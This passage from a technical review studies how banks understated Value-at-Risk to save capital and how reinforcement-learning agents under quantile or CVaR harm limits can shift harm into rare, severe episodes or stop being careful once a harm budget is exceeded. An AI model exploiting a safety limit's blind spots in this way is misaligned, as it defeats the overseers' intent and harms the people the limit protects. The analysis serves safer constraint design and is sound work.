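Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks respond to this incentive. They collected reported VaR and exceptions for 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, which gave them 497 quarterly observations. A correct VaR would give 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the average was 0.54. The timing was much less reassuring:

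| Period | Exceptions per bank and quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Before the crisis, losses exceeded VaR only about once in 700 trading days, so banks were, if anything, overstating it. Losses exceeded VaR much more often in 2007, but that doesn't prove banks were dishonest. Markets became far more volatile than the past data in the models, so even a model built in good faith would have underestimated the losses.

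Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had the exceptions, comparing each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, an increase of over twice the sample average. A bank with little capital may well take larger risks, but if it reported VaR honestly, those risks would raise its reported VaR and leave the frequency of exceptions unchanged.

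One remaining innocent explanation is that the crisis hit some banks harder than others, draining their capital and breaking their models at the same time. To address this, the study compares banks just above and just below the step in the penalty between four and five exceptions. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the step had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it.

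Modelling skill is unlikely to change so sharply between four exceptions and five. But exceptions cluster, and most banks near that threshold presumably got there during the crisis, so this evidence comes largely from one episode.

Reported VaR also responded less to recent market volatility when a bank had little capital, which suggests that banks used their discretion over volatility estimates. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, similarly found that among banks lending in the same syndicate, those with less capital report lower credit risk. This comparison is less confounded than the VaR one because the banks are assessing the same loan.

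So there is good evidence that banks short of capital understated VaR, but much less that banks did so in general.

### Choosing a convenient model

Danielsson and Zhou state that banks can easily underreport VaR on purpose without breaking the rules, because the rules leave many modelling choices open.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined those choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. Regulators require at least one year of past market data, and banks that used more than a year reported a VaR about 50% higher than banks that used the minimum. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates random market scenarios from a fitted model, reported a VaR about 10% higher than banks that used other methods, such as replaying past market movements. Outside volatile periods, the choices that lowered VaR did not lead to frequent exceptions,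 so the regulators' check would rarely have caught those choices.

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. This looks like the behaviour that Begley and colleagues inferred from exceptions, but one choice does not fit. A bank can calculate ten-day VaR directly or multiply its one-day VaR by √10. Multiplying gave a figure 13% higher, yet low-equity banks were more likely to do it. A bank that picked its model purely to save capital would have calculated ten-day VaR directly. Some banks may also have preferred replaying past data to Monte Carlo simulation because it is simpler.

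Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, counted 252 model changes at 17 banks over the same years, 146 of which lowered capital requirements. Among the banks that disclosed amounts, changes that loosened the model cut required capital by over $125 million per quarter on average, while changes that tightened it added just over $50 million. The extra capital required because of exceptions averaged only about $11 million.

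These figures show the incentive clearly. They don't show that the looser models were wrong, since models can also overstate risk, as many evidently did before 2007.

Sizova also estimates that each additional exception in the past year made a bank 10 percentage points less likely to change its model, although the penalties for exceptions are meant to encourage changes. To estimate the causal effect, she predicts exceptions from stock market volatility multiplied by the number of enforcement powers the bank's supervisor has. This method works only if that product affects model changes solely through exceptions. The estimate is less reliable than the simple counts because supervisors with more powers might well influence a bank's models in other ways.

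### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London held positions so large that one of its traders became known as the London Whale.

The office broke its VaR limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), in a passage reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), reports that managers mostly ignored breaches or ended them by raising the limit, and that traders and risk staff attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. It also reports that analysts concluded the existing VaR model overstated risk, and that the office hurriedly adopted another in late January 2012, while it was in breach.

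The new model showed a much lower VaR. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that approval for changing how the bank measured risk went as high as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and that the London office broke its risk rules 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers also pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months.

After the trade failed, JPMorgan went back to the old model and gave the impression that the new one had contained a serious error. Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) casts doubt on this and argues that the bank knew the new model would allow much larger risks. The two accounts are partly compatible, because people who want a lower risk estimate may not look hard for the error that produced it.

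The case is strong evidence of understatement, because the office replaced its risk measure just when that measure was a problem for it. It is much weaker evidence of tail shifting. These accounts describe traders who exceeded their limits and a bank that lowered its estimate of the quantile, not positions built to keep losses inside the quantile while enlarging those beyond it. With no VaR limit, the office could have taken the same positions without changing its model.

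### Tail risk before the 2008 crisis

The best-known evidence that banks held extreme tail risks comes from mortgage securities. In *Manufacturing Tail Risk*, Acharya, Cooley and colleagues (2009) argue that large financial institutions caused the 2007–2009 crisis by building up such risks while holding too little capital against them.

The securities divided the income from a pool of loans into layers called tranches. Losses fell first on the lowest tranche, and the top one lost money only after the others had been wiped out. Rating agencies gave the top tranches their highest grade, AAA. The holder of a top tranche earned a little extra almost every year and lost heavily only if a great many borrowers defaulted together. Acharya and colleagues compare this to selling insurance against an economic catastrophe. In June 2006 the premium on such tranches was twice the premium for insurance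 against default by a typical AAA-rated company.

Banks were supposed to sell these securities to outside investors. But by 2007, banks, securities dealers and the US government-sponsored mortgage companies held $789 billion of the AAA tranches backed by riskier mortgages, about half of the total. Acharya and colleagues estimated the losses on those holdings at $158 billion to $473 billion.

Capital rules made the tranches attractive. The basic requirement was 8%, but ordinary mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of them. AAA securities counted at a fifth, so it needed only $1.60 per $100. Some banks also moved securities into separate companies and guaranteed those companies' debts. The banks still carried the risk, but the rules required almost no capital for guarantees that lasted less than a year, so the banks used short guarantees and renewed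 them.

This is strong descriptive evidence that banks held tail risks which their regulatory measures largely missed. But those measures were mostly fixed weights for credit risk, so the holdings provide little evidence about VaR itself. They also don't show what the banks believed. Acharya and colleagues suggest that managers were betting against a catastrophe or had horizons too short to care about one, but some managers may have trusted the ratings.

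Begley and colleagues counted 25 exceptions, or days when losses exceeded VaR, at the Swiss bank UBS in its worst quarter. That is roughly two trading days in every five. If the model had estimated the quantile correctly, losses would have exceeded VaR on only about 1% of days, however large the losses beyond it were. The model therefore had the quantile itself wrong, at least for the conditions of that quarter. Daníelsson had warned in 2001 that models built on data from calm markets offer little guidance in a crisis, because people who normally trade in different directions all start selling at once.

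### A reason to want tail risk without any VaR rule

Banks may seek tail risk for reasons unrelated to quantile-based risk limits. *Capital Regulation and Tail Risk* (Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2011) studies a model in which shareholders have limited liability and the government insures deposits.

In their numerical example, a bank invests 100 in one of two projects. The safe one returns 103. The risky one returns 114 with probability 50%, 92 with probability 49% and nothing with probability 1%, for an average of 102.08, which is 0.92 less than the safe one. If the risky project returns nothing, the deposit insurer bears the loss beyond the bank's capital. For a bank with capital of 8, that loss is 92, and a 1% chance of passing it on is worth 0.92 to the shareholders. This exactly offsets the lower average return, so a bank chooses the risky project only if its capital is below 8.

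Small changes in the tail have large effects on this threshold. If the chance of losing everything rises to 1.1%, and good results become slightly more common to keep the average the same, the bank chooses the safe project only if it has capital of at least 16.4. If the chance rises to 2%, it needs at least 54.

Perotti and colleagues then add a minimum capital ratio. A bank that falls below the minimum must either raise new capital, which is expensive, or close. This can deter a bank with moderate capital from the risky project, because a return of 92 would put it below the minimum. A bank with more capital can absorb that return and still meet the minimum, so it may gamble. Among these better-capitalized banks, only those with a great deal of capital choose the safe project.

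The pattern resembles tail shifting, since the penalty discourages moderate losses but not the worst one. Yet at any given level of capital, the minimum ratio deters some banks from the risky project and never causes a bank to switch to it from the safe one. The harm arises when a bank raises extra capital so that it can gamble without risking the penalty. The model has no VaR limit and uses no data, so it can be used to explain why banks might want tail risk, but not to show that VaR rules increased it.

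### Whether VaR rules increased the tail

There is little causal evidence on whether VaR rules led banks to shift risk into the tail. The studies of exceptions and model choice measure whether banks reported their risk accurately, and the evidence on pre-crisis holdings has no comparison group. None of this work compares the tail risk of banks under a VaR rule with that of similar banks without one.

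In 2013 the US Federal Reserve tightened its market-risk rules and required more detailed reporting. Sizova compared six affected US banks with banks in Canada and Europe before and after the change. The US banks' reported VaR fell by about 35% relative to the other banks', and their exceptions rose to about 1.5 times the previous level. She concludes that the new rules left more room for misreporting.

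However, most of the fall in reported VaR probably reflects lower risk. If the banks had cut reported VaR by 35% and kept their risks the same, exceptions should have risen much more than they did. With normally distributed losses and a correct VaR to begin with, they would have become more than six times as common. Exceptions were also so rare in those years, at about 0.2 per quarter across the sample, that a 50% increase would still leave them well below the 0.63 per quarter that a correct VaR produces.

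Even the lower risk may have had another cause, because the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading by US banks on their own account, came into force during the same period. The study also doesn't measure how large losses beyond VaR might have been. A bank could have reduced its everyday risks while keeping or increasing its exposure to a catastrophe, and neither VaR nor the count of exceptions would have shown it.

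An effect of the size that theory predicts would be hard to detect. In Basak and Shapiro's model, a Value-at-Risk limit makes an investor lose 1% to 10% more in the worst states. Researchers have data on fewer than 20 large banks and one major crisis, in which losses depended far more on how many mortgage securities a bank held.

Daníelsson argues that a VaR limit could make a crash worse for everyone, even if no bank had arranged its positions to exploit the quantile. When Russia defaulted in 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many institutions over their risk limits at once. They all sold volatile assets, and prices fell further.

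But he offers no comparison with a market without such limits, and he concedes that most banks would cut their positions after a shock anyway. The crash of 1987 followed a similar course without VaR regulation, when investors who used the same hedging method all tried to sell at once. Capital charges are also less likely than trading limits to have caused the selling, because they depended largely on VaR averaged over a quarter and so responded slowly to a sudden fall in prices.

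Some theory predicts that VaR rules make banks safer. Mariathasan and colleagues cite a model by Cuoco and Liu in which a bank reports its own VaR and faces higher capital requirements if its losses exceed the reported figure too often. If that threat is strong enough, the bank reports honestly and takes less risk. The actual penalties probably cost banks too little to meet this condition, but the model shows that the effect of a VaR rule depends on the penalty as well as on the risk measure.

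### From VaR to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee's 2019 standard replaced 99% VaR with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level (CVaR with α = 2.5%) as the basis for market-risk capital. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33, so the switch matters mainly for portfolios with heavier tails.

Daníelsson wrote that expected shortfall (CVaR) would make his option trade impossible. In the example above, CVaR at α = 2.5% is 12 both before and after the trade, because the trade only moves losses around within the worst 2.5% of days and, at fair prices, leaves their average unchanged. Under CVaR, a bank no longer gains from the trade, but the measure does not reflect the doubling of its worst loss.

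The bank also gains if insurance against the worst 0.5% of days costs twice its average payout, as it might if buyers fear a crash. The bank then needs to sell only 2.5 options to pay for its protection. Its worst loss rises from 20 to 30, while CVaR at α = 2.5% falls from 12 to 10. The bank also makes an expected profit on the trade, because it sells more of the overpriced insurance than it buys.

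Switching to expected shortfall doesn't remove the reporting problems either. Banks still estimate it with their own models, and Mariathasan and colleagues point out that it is more sensitive than VaR to how much past data a bank uses. Regulators still use VaR to check those models and to set the extra capital for exceptions. Sizova says the new standard cuts that extra capital by half.

A separate part of the reforms may restrain banks more. It keeps the risk weights from a bank's own model at or above 72.5% of those given by a standard formula. This floor limits what a bank can gain by lowering its risk estimate, whether through an option trade or a more convenient model, but only as far as the standard formula captures the risk.

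## How reinforcement learning enforces quantile and CVaR limits

Unlike a bank's traders, who can read their risk limit and look for ways around it, a learning agent usually never receives its limit. The training algorithm applies the limit by changing the policy in small steps that make some episodes more likely and others less likely. What the agent learns about severe harm therefore depends on how much weight severe episodes have in those steps.

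### One round of training

Chow and colleagues worked out the basic method for both kinds of limit. One round of training has five steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the reward R and the harm C of each.
2. Estimate the risk. For a quantile limit, this is the share of episodes with C > ℓ. For a CVaR limit, it is ν plus the average of (C − ν)⁺/α, where ν is the algorithm's current estimate of VaR.
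3. Under a CVaR limit, correct ν. It goes up if more than a share α of the episodes exceeded it, and down if fewer did.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise the average reward minus λ times the risk.
5. Raise the multiplier λ if the estimated risk is above the limit. Otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

The loop corrects ν in the largest steps and λ in the smallest, so ν has time to settle before the policy changes much, and the policy has time to settle before λ changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the loop then converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change can improve within the limit. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of bounded length, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and at least one policy whose risk is strictly below the limit. It does not cover how much harm the agent does before the loop converges.

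The loop also needs a lot of data. Chow and colleagues set N to 500,000 for a test problem of at most 20 steps. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which uses the same CVaR gradients to train walking robots, calls the direct policy update fragile in practice. It instead builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

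### What the two gradients respond to

A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises some average fastest. For any quantity f(C) that depends on an episode's harm,

∇E[f(C)] = E[f(C) · S], with S = the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps of the episode

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, so S is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The derivation starts by writing the average as a sum over all possible episodes. The gradient of an episode's probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm is a sum of policy terms, one per step, and environment terms, which have zero gradient because they don't depend on the policy.

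Nothing in this formula requires f to be smooth. For a quantile limit, f is 1 if C exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise:

∇P(C > ℓ) = E[1{C > ℓ} · S]

For a CVaR limit, f is the excess over ν, divided by α:

∇CVaR(C) = E[(C − ν)⁺ · S] / α

VaR also shifts when the policy changes, but VaR is the value of ν that minimizes Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. A small shift therefore has no first-order effect on the formula's value, so the algorithm can treat ν as fixed.

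The policy update makes each episode's actions more or less likely in proportion to R − λw, where w is the factor that multiplies S. The earlier example had an agent that causes a harm of 30 in 6% of episodes and 500 in another 4%, with α = 5% and a harm line of 25.

| Limit | Weight w of an episode with harm 30 | Weight w of an episode with harm 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 30 | 500 |
| Quantile | 1 | 1 |
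| CVaR | 0 | 9,400 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, because λ sets the overall scale. This agent's VaR is 30, so the CVaR gradient gives weight only to the severe episodes. The quantile gradient weights both kinds equally, and the mild episodes are the better target because eliminating them meets the limit, leaving 4% of episodes above the threshold. Eliminating the severe ones would leave 6%, which is too many.

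The multiplier can also push an agent into a worse tail than it would have had without a limit. Suppose the agent can choose between policies A and B from the first section and a harmless one. A (a harm of 30 in 10% of episodes) earns a reward of 10, B (500 in 4%) earns 9, and the harmless policy earns 7. Without a limit, the agent learns A. Under the quantile limit, A is in breach, so λ rises, and the three policies score

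10 − 0.10λ for A, 9 − 0.04λ for B, and 7 for the harmless policy

B scores higher than A once λ reaches about 17. The harmless policy would score higher than B only at 50, but λ never reaches 50 because B meets the limit. If the policy can mix A and B, the best mixture behaves like B in five-sixths of episodes and like A in the rest, which uses exactly the 5% allowance. Compared with A alone, this mixture raises mean harm from 3 to 17 and CVaR from 30 to 343.

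With a CVaR limit of 25, the penalty is 30λ on A and 400λ on B. B can never overtake A, and the agent moves from A towards the harmless policy.

In this example λ does the work of the flat bonus in Basak and Shapiro's proof.

### Harm after the line has been crossed

The best policy under either limit depends on how much harm the episode has already caused. Chow and colleagues therefore add a running balance b to the state. It starts at ℓ for a quantile limit or ν for a CVaR limit, and each step's cost reduces it. (With discounting, the algorithm also rescales the balance at each step.) At the end of the episode the agent pays

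λ · 1{b ≤ 0} under a quantile limit, or λ · (−b)⁺/α under a CVaR limit

This turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. It also exposes an incentive within the episode. If costs are never negative, an agent that has exceeded the threshold of a quantile limit receives the same penalty, λ, whatever it does next, so further harm adds nothing. Under a CVaR limit, each further unit of harm adds λ/α to the penalty, and under an expected-cost limit it adds λ.

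An agent can exploit this only if it can tell that it has exceeded its budget. A policy that depends on the current state alone often can't, because a robot may be in the same state after hitting three obstacles as after hitting none. Adding the remaining budget to the policy's input helps the agent meet the limit more efficiently, but also lets it detect when caution no longer helps it do so. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) trains such policies, using the rounded remaining budget and the time step as inputs. The rounding is conservative, so a policy that passes the paper's test also meets the original limit as long as the error bounds hold. This guarantee limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. Ending the episode once the budget is exceeded would remove the incentive in training, but a deployed robot can't always stop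 where it is.

### Constraining the quantile step by step

In Chow's loop, all the actions in an episode share one score, so a single careless action is penalized no more than the hundreds of careful ones around it. Most current algorithms instead estimate how much each action adds to the total. This is easy for expected cost, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the gradient of an expected-cost limit can be calculated much like that of the reward. A quantile of the total cost doesn't break down into a sum over steps.

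Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found an approximate breakdown. Their algorithm, QCPO, adds a correction c̃ to the cost of each step so that

VaR ≈ E[Σ γᵗ (cₜ + c̃ₜ)]

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The right side is an ordinary expected cost, so standard methods apply. The correction depends on a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the total harm is to land exactly on VaR after the action than before it. QCPO estimates the densities by fitting a Weibull curve, a flexible formula for tails, to the highest quantiles that its network predicts.

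The multiplier now prices the distance between VaR and the line, where Chow's prices the excess probability. That changes how fast λ reacts, but it does nothing for the tail. Differentiating P(C > VaR) = α gives

∇VaR = E[1{C > VaR} · S] / p(VaR)

where p(VaR) is the density of harm at VaR. Every episode beyond the quantile still has the same weight.

The approximation's error is at most εR / ((1 − ε)(1 − γ)), where R is roughly the largest change in VaR that one step can cause and ε measures how unevenly harm is spread around VaR. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the bound is 11, which is large compared with the limit of 15 in Jung's experiments. The proof also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that harm has a smooth distribution without gaps.

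That last assumption rules out the cases of most interest here. If an action is certain to push total harm far beyond VaR, the chance of total harm landing exactly on VaR is zero, as it is for an action that guarantees no harm. The density ratio is then zero for both actions, so the correction is the same for both. The proof excludes distributions like that of Basak and Shapiro's optimal plan, which has no losses between 10% and 60%.

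Jung and colleagues argue for constraining a quantile because a maker of self-driving cars needs to guarantee the probability of an accident, whereas an insurer setting premiums needs the average cost of one. They also see it as an advantage that QCPO uses its full allowance of violations, because this earns more reward. The argument is reasonable if all accidents are about equally bad, but if they aren't, an agent that uses its whole allowance may use it on the worst ones.

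### Using the variance to bound the quantile

Tangri and Calliess take a different route to a quantile limit, and it brings severity back in. They start from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²) for any x > 0

Set x to ℓ − μ, the distance from the mean to the harm line. The chance of crossing the line is then certain to be at most α if the right side is, which rearranges to

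μ + σ √((1 − α)/α) ≤ ℓ

At α = 5% the square root is 4.36, so the line must be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this to three policies from the first section.

| Policy | VaR | CVaR | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harm of 30 in 10% of episodes | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| B: harm of 500 in 4% | 0 | 400 | 447 |
| C: harm of 15,000 in 0.01% | 0 | 30 | 655 |

The bound ranks C as the worst of the three, although C has the same CVaR as A. A rare harm of size h and probability p has a standard deviation of about h√p, so doubling its size and halving its probability raises the standard deviation by about 41% but leaves CVaR unchanged. In this respect the Cantelli limit resembles Armstrong and Brigo's limit on squared losses.

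The Cantelli bound is also the highest VaR, and the highest CVaR, that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have. A policy that meets the Cantelli limit therefore also meets a CVaR limit with the same threshold. So an algorithm meant to enforce a quantile limit enforces a stricter constraint than a CVaR limit.

This strictness excludes some good policies. If harm is spread evenly between 0 and 20, it never reaches a threshold of 25, but the bound is 35. The bound can also fall when harm increases, so it violates monotonicity, as the mean plus one standard deviation does. An agent that causes a harm of 20 in half of its episodes and none in the rest has a bound of 54. If it caused a harm of 20 in every episode, the standard deviation would be zero and the bound would fall to 20.

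To calculate the variance step by step, Tangri and Calliess write the square of total harm as a sum. Without discounting,

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

where yₜ is the harm that the episode has caused before step t. The second term makes a unit of harm more expensive the more harm there has already been. After a total of 26, the next unit adds 53 to the square. A quantile limit of 25 would charge nothing for that unit.

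Their algorithm, Canary, has no multiplier. It extends constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a small optimization problem at every update: find the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets the limit and stays within a trust region, a maximum distance from the current policy. Canary checks two conditions,

((1 − α)/α) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ

The first condition is the square of the bound. The second is needed because a policy that always causes a harm of 100 has no variance and would therefore satisfy the first.

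Tangri and Calliess prove that, if costs are bounded, an update that solves this problem can exceed the limit only by a bounded amount. The proof ignores errors in estimating the mean and variance. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite without discounting, and their experiments use undiscounted costs. When no policy in the trust region satisfies both conditions, Canary instead reduces the violation, with no guarantee on the quantile limit. In two of the three test environments, every run ended with the Cantelli condition still violated. Most runs still met the quantile limit because of the Cantelli bound's safety margin.

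### Critics that predict the tail

Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future reward or cost from a state and action. The critic gives feedback on every action and lets the algorithm learn from old episodes as well as new ones. For a CVaR limit, the critic has to predict more than the mean cost.

The simplest choice is to predict the mean and the variance and assume that harm follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Yang and co-authors' WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) does this, and so do Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*. With φ and Φ for the normal density and distribution function, CVaR is then

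μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

At α = 5%, the Gaussian CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, a multiplier less than half of Cantelli's 4.36. It gives 22, 222 and 311 for policies A, B and C, whose true values are 30, 400 and 30. Even with the exact mean and variance, a Gaussian critic would therefore pass A under a CVaR limit of 25 and underestimate B's CVaR by almost half. It would overestimate C's CVaR, which makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

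Tangri and Calliess checked the Gaussian assumption on two of their trained agents. The harm line was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, respectively, so under a normal distribution, violations would almost never occur. They actually occurred about two million and 30,000 times more often than a normal distribution would imply.

Kim and Oh combine the Gaussian formula with a trust region. They prove an upper bound on the CVaR of the next policy, which tightens as that policy gets closer to the current one. The proof assumes that total cost is Gaussian. It also doesn't fully apply to the algorithm they run, because they drop the bound's distance terms, which would make the updates very small, and rely on the trust region alone. They prefer this approach to a multiplier because large violations early in training can drive λ so high that WCSAC's policy becomes overly cautious.

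A quantile critic avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) presents SL-SAC, whose cost critic takes a fraction τ as input and predicts the corresponding quantile of future cost. For the 95% quantile, training penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where about 5% of outcomes lie above it. SL-SAC then estimates CVaR by averaging several predictions between the 95% and 100% quantiles.

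Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root mean square error over all quantiles. At α = 5%, this bound is about 4.5δ. It is small only if δ is small, and nobody can measure δ without knowing the true distribution. If a critic misses policy B's severe harm and predicts zero at every quantile, δ is 100, the bound is 447, and the actual error is 400.

WCSAC also uses its critic to set the multiplier λ, so a critic that underestimates the tail keeps the penalty too low. SL-SAC improves on this by comparing the limit with the CVaR of recent complete episodes. But λ still multiplies the critic's prediction in the policy update, so raising λ adds no penalty if the critic predicts no harm.

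*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds a CVaR penalty with a fixed weight to the critic's training loss instead of using a multiplier. It proves that the predicted costs converge, but not that CVaR stays below any chosen level, a guarantee that fixed penalties usually lack.

### Single states and whole episodes

An operator who limits harm per episode cares about the undiscounted total for the episode, but a critic predicts discounted cost from the current state onwards. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines its limit on the discounted cost of the whole episode and then approximates it with a critic for individual states and actions.

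Discounting alone can make a distant catastrophe count for little. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 with a harm of 500 adds only 3.3 to the discounted total at the start. Chow and colleagues discount costs under their CVaR limit. They do not discount them under their quantile limit, reasoning that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

Averaging CVaR over states causes another error. Suppose a robot starts each episode in one of 20 rooms, chosen at random. In one room it always causes a harm of 100, and in the others it causes none. The room determines the harm, so the CVaR from each starting state is either 100 or 0, and the average over the rooms is 5. But the CVaR across all episodes at α = 5% is 100. SL-SAC's multiplier would reflect the 100, because it uses complete episodes, but its policy update averages the critic's predictions over states.

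Some methods limit the harm of single steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to the costs of individual steps, weighted by how often the agent visits each situation. Suppose two agents run episodes of 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The first agent takes ten unsafe steps at random points in every episode. The second takes no unsafe steps in 99% of episodes and only unsafe steps in the other 1%. For both agents, 1% of all steps are unsafe, so every statistic of single-step cost is the same. But the CVaR of total episode cost at α = 5% is 10 for the first agent and 200 for the second.

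### Plans that change midway

Even with a perfect critic, the plan that looks best by CVaR at the start of an episode may not look best later. Expected cost avoids this problem because the mean cost of an episode is the average of the mean costs from each possible next state, which is not true of CVaR in general.

Suppose a drone meets a storm in 5% of its flights and causes no harm in the others. In a storm it can land at once, with a certain harm of 40, or fly on, with a 20% chance of a harm of 100. At α = 5%, CVaR is the average harm across the flights with storms. Calculated at take-off, it is 40 for landing and 20 for flying on, so a CVaR limit of 25 requires the drone to fly on. But once the storm has begun, the worst 5% of outcomes from flying on all have a harm of 100, so CVaR is now 100 for flying on and still 40 for landing. A drone that recalculates CVaR during the storm will therefore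 land, and the CVaR across all its flights will be 40, which breaks the limit that the original plan met.

The running balance solves this because the drone keeps the threshold from take-off and doesn't choose a new one in the storm. The drawback is that the policy then depends on the past. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally does, but that researchers often train policies without memory because such policies are simpler.

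A designer can also build recalculation into the risk measure by taking, at each step, the CVaR of the CVaR from the next step onwards. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only risk measures that iterate a one-step measure in this way produce consistent plans. Under such a measure, the drone plans to land and keeps to that plan. But the measure no longer describes the worst 5% of flights. CVaR at α = 5% can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 20, and the iterated version can do so at every step, giving a factor of up to 8,000 after three steps. The iterated version is therefore far more sensitive to rare disasters and may leave an agent very little it is allowed to do.

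Another popular approach measures CVaR over the whole episode and tracks how the tail mass changes from state to state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this approach can give the wrong answer. Their counterexample uses rewards. The version below restates it in terms of harm and adds 100 to every outcome to avoid negative numbers.

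An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 50%. State 2 always leads to a harm of 90. In state 1 the agent can accept a harm of 100, or gamble on a 40% chance of 150 and a 60% chance of none. If it accepts, the worst half of episodes are those that start in state 1, and CVaR is 100. If it gambles, the worst half is the 20% of episodes with a harm of 150 plus 30% with a harm of 90, and CVaR is 114. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the method computes 96.

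In its dual form, CVaR is the highest mean harm over a set of reweighted probabilities. The correct calculation fixes the agent's policy first and then finds the worst reweighting for it. The error comes from reversing this order, which lets the agent pick a different action for each reweighting. If state 1 gets all the weight, the agent gambles, for an average harm of 60. If state 1 gets little weight, the agent accepts the harm of 100. The worst case is a weight of 60%, where both actions give 96. No real policy can achieve 96, because the agent has to choose without knowing the weights. Under a limit of 97, the method would therefore show the limit as met even though every policy breaches it.

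Using a finer grid of tail masses doesn't fix the error. The method calculates CVaR correctly for a fixed policy and fails only when it also has to choose the policy, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years. The error comes from a different 2015 paper by Chow and co-authors, and Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that repeat it. Methods that keep a running balance, including the training loop described above, are unaffected.

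The same approach does work for VaR. The calculation finds the best way to divide the tail mass among the states, and the agent chooses the best action, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. An exact planner of this kind can therefore optimize a quantile correctly, while the CVaR version may underestimate the risk of the policy it returns.

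## What trained agents do in their worst episodes

The multiplier example used three invented policies to show how a quantile limit can move an agent from frequent mild harm to rare severe harm. In a real task, a policy that makes this trade may not exist, or training may never find it. An agent's worst episodes can also be bad because it has learned the task badly. The experiments so far mostly show how bad those episodes are under limits on expected cost or CVaR, and provide much less evidence about quantile limits.

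### An experiment that would show tail shifting

The most direct test is to train the same algorithm on the same task with and without a quantile limit, using several random seeds for each, and compare the worst episodes. A third group under a CVaR limit would help explain the result. If tail losses grew under the quantile limit but not under the CVaR limit, the likely cause would be that the quantile limit ignores how severe those losses are.

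The agents being compared must also have similar returns, where the return is an episode's total reward. A robot that has stopped attempting its task may still drift into a hazard and get stuck there. Its worst episodes may be terrible, but it gained no reward in exchange for them, so premise 2 doesn't hold.

The average harm across harmful episodes can be a misleading measure of severity, because it can rise even when no episode has become worse. The earlier agent causes a harm of 30 in 6% of episodes and 500 in another 4%, so its harmful episodes average 218. If a limit removes the harm in the 6% and changes nothing else, that average rises to 500. CVaR at a fixed tail mass avoids the problem, since it falls slightly in this case. The share of episodes above a second, much higher line would also work.

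None of the papers examined runs this test for a quantile limit.

### Violation rates and averages without severity

Jung and colleagues trained agents on three navigation tasks, using ten seeds per setting. Each step spent touching a hazard or another wrong object added 1 to an episode's cost, and the harm threshold was 15. Under an expected-cost limit of 15, agents exceeded the threshold in about 35% of episodes. QCPO, which enforces a quantile limit, kept that share close to its targets of 10% and 20%, but with a lower return. The main results cover only returns and violation rates, so they don't show whether the episodes that still exceeded the threshold had a cost of 16 or 600.

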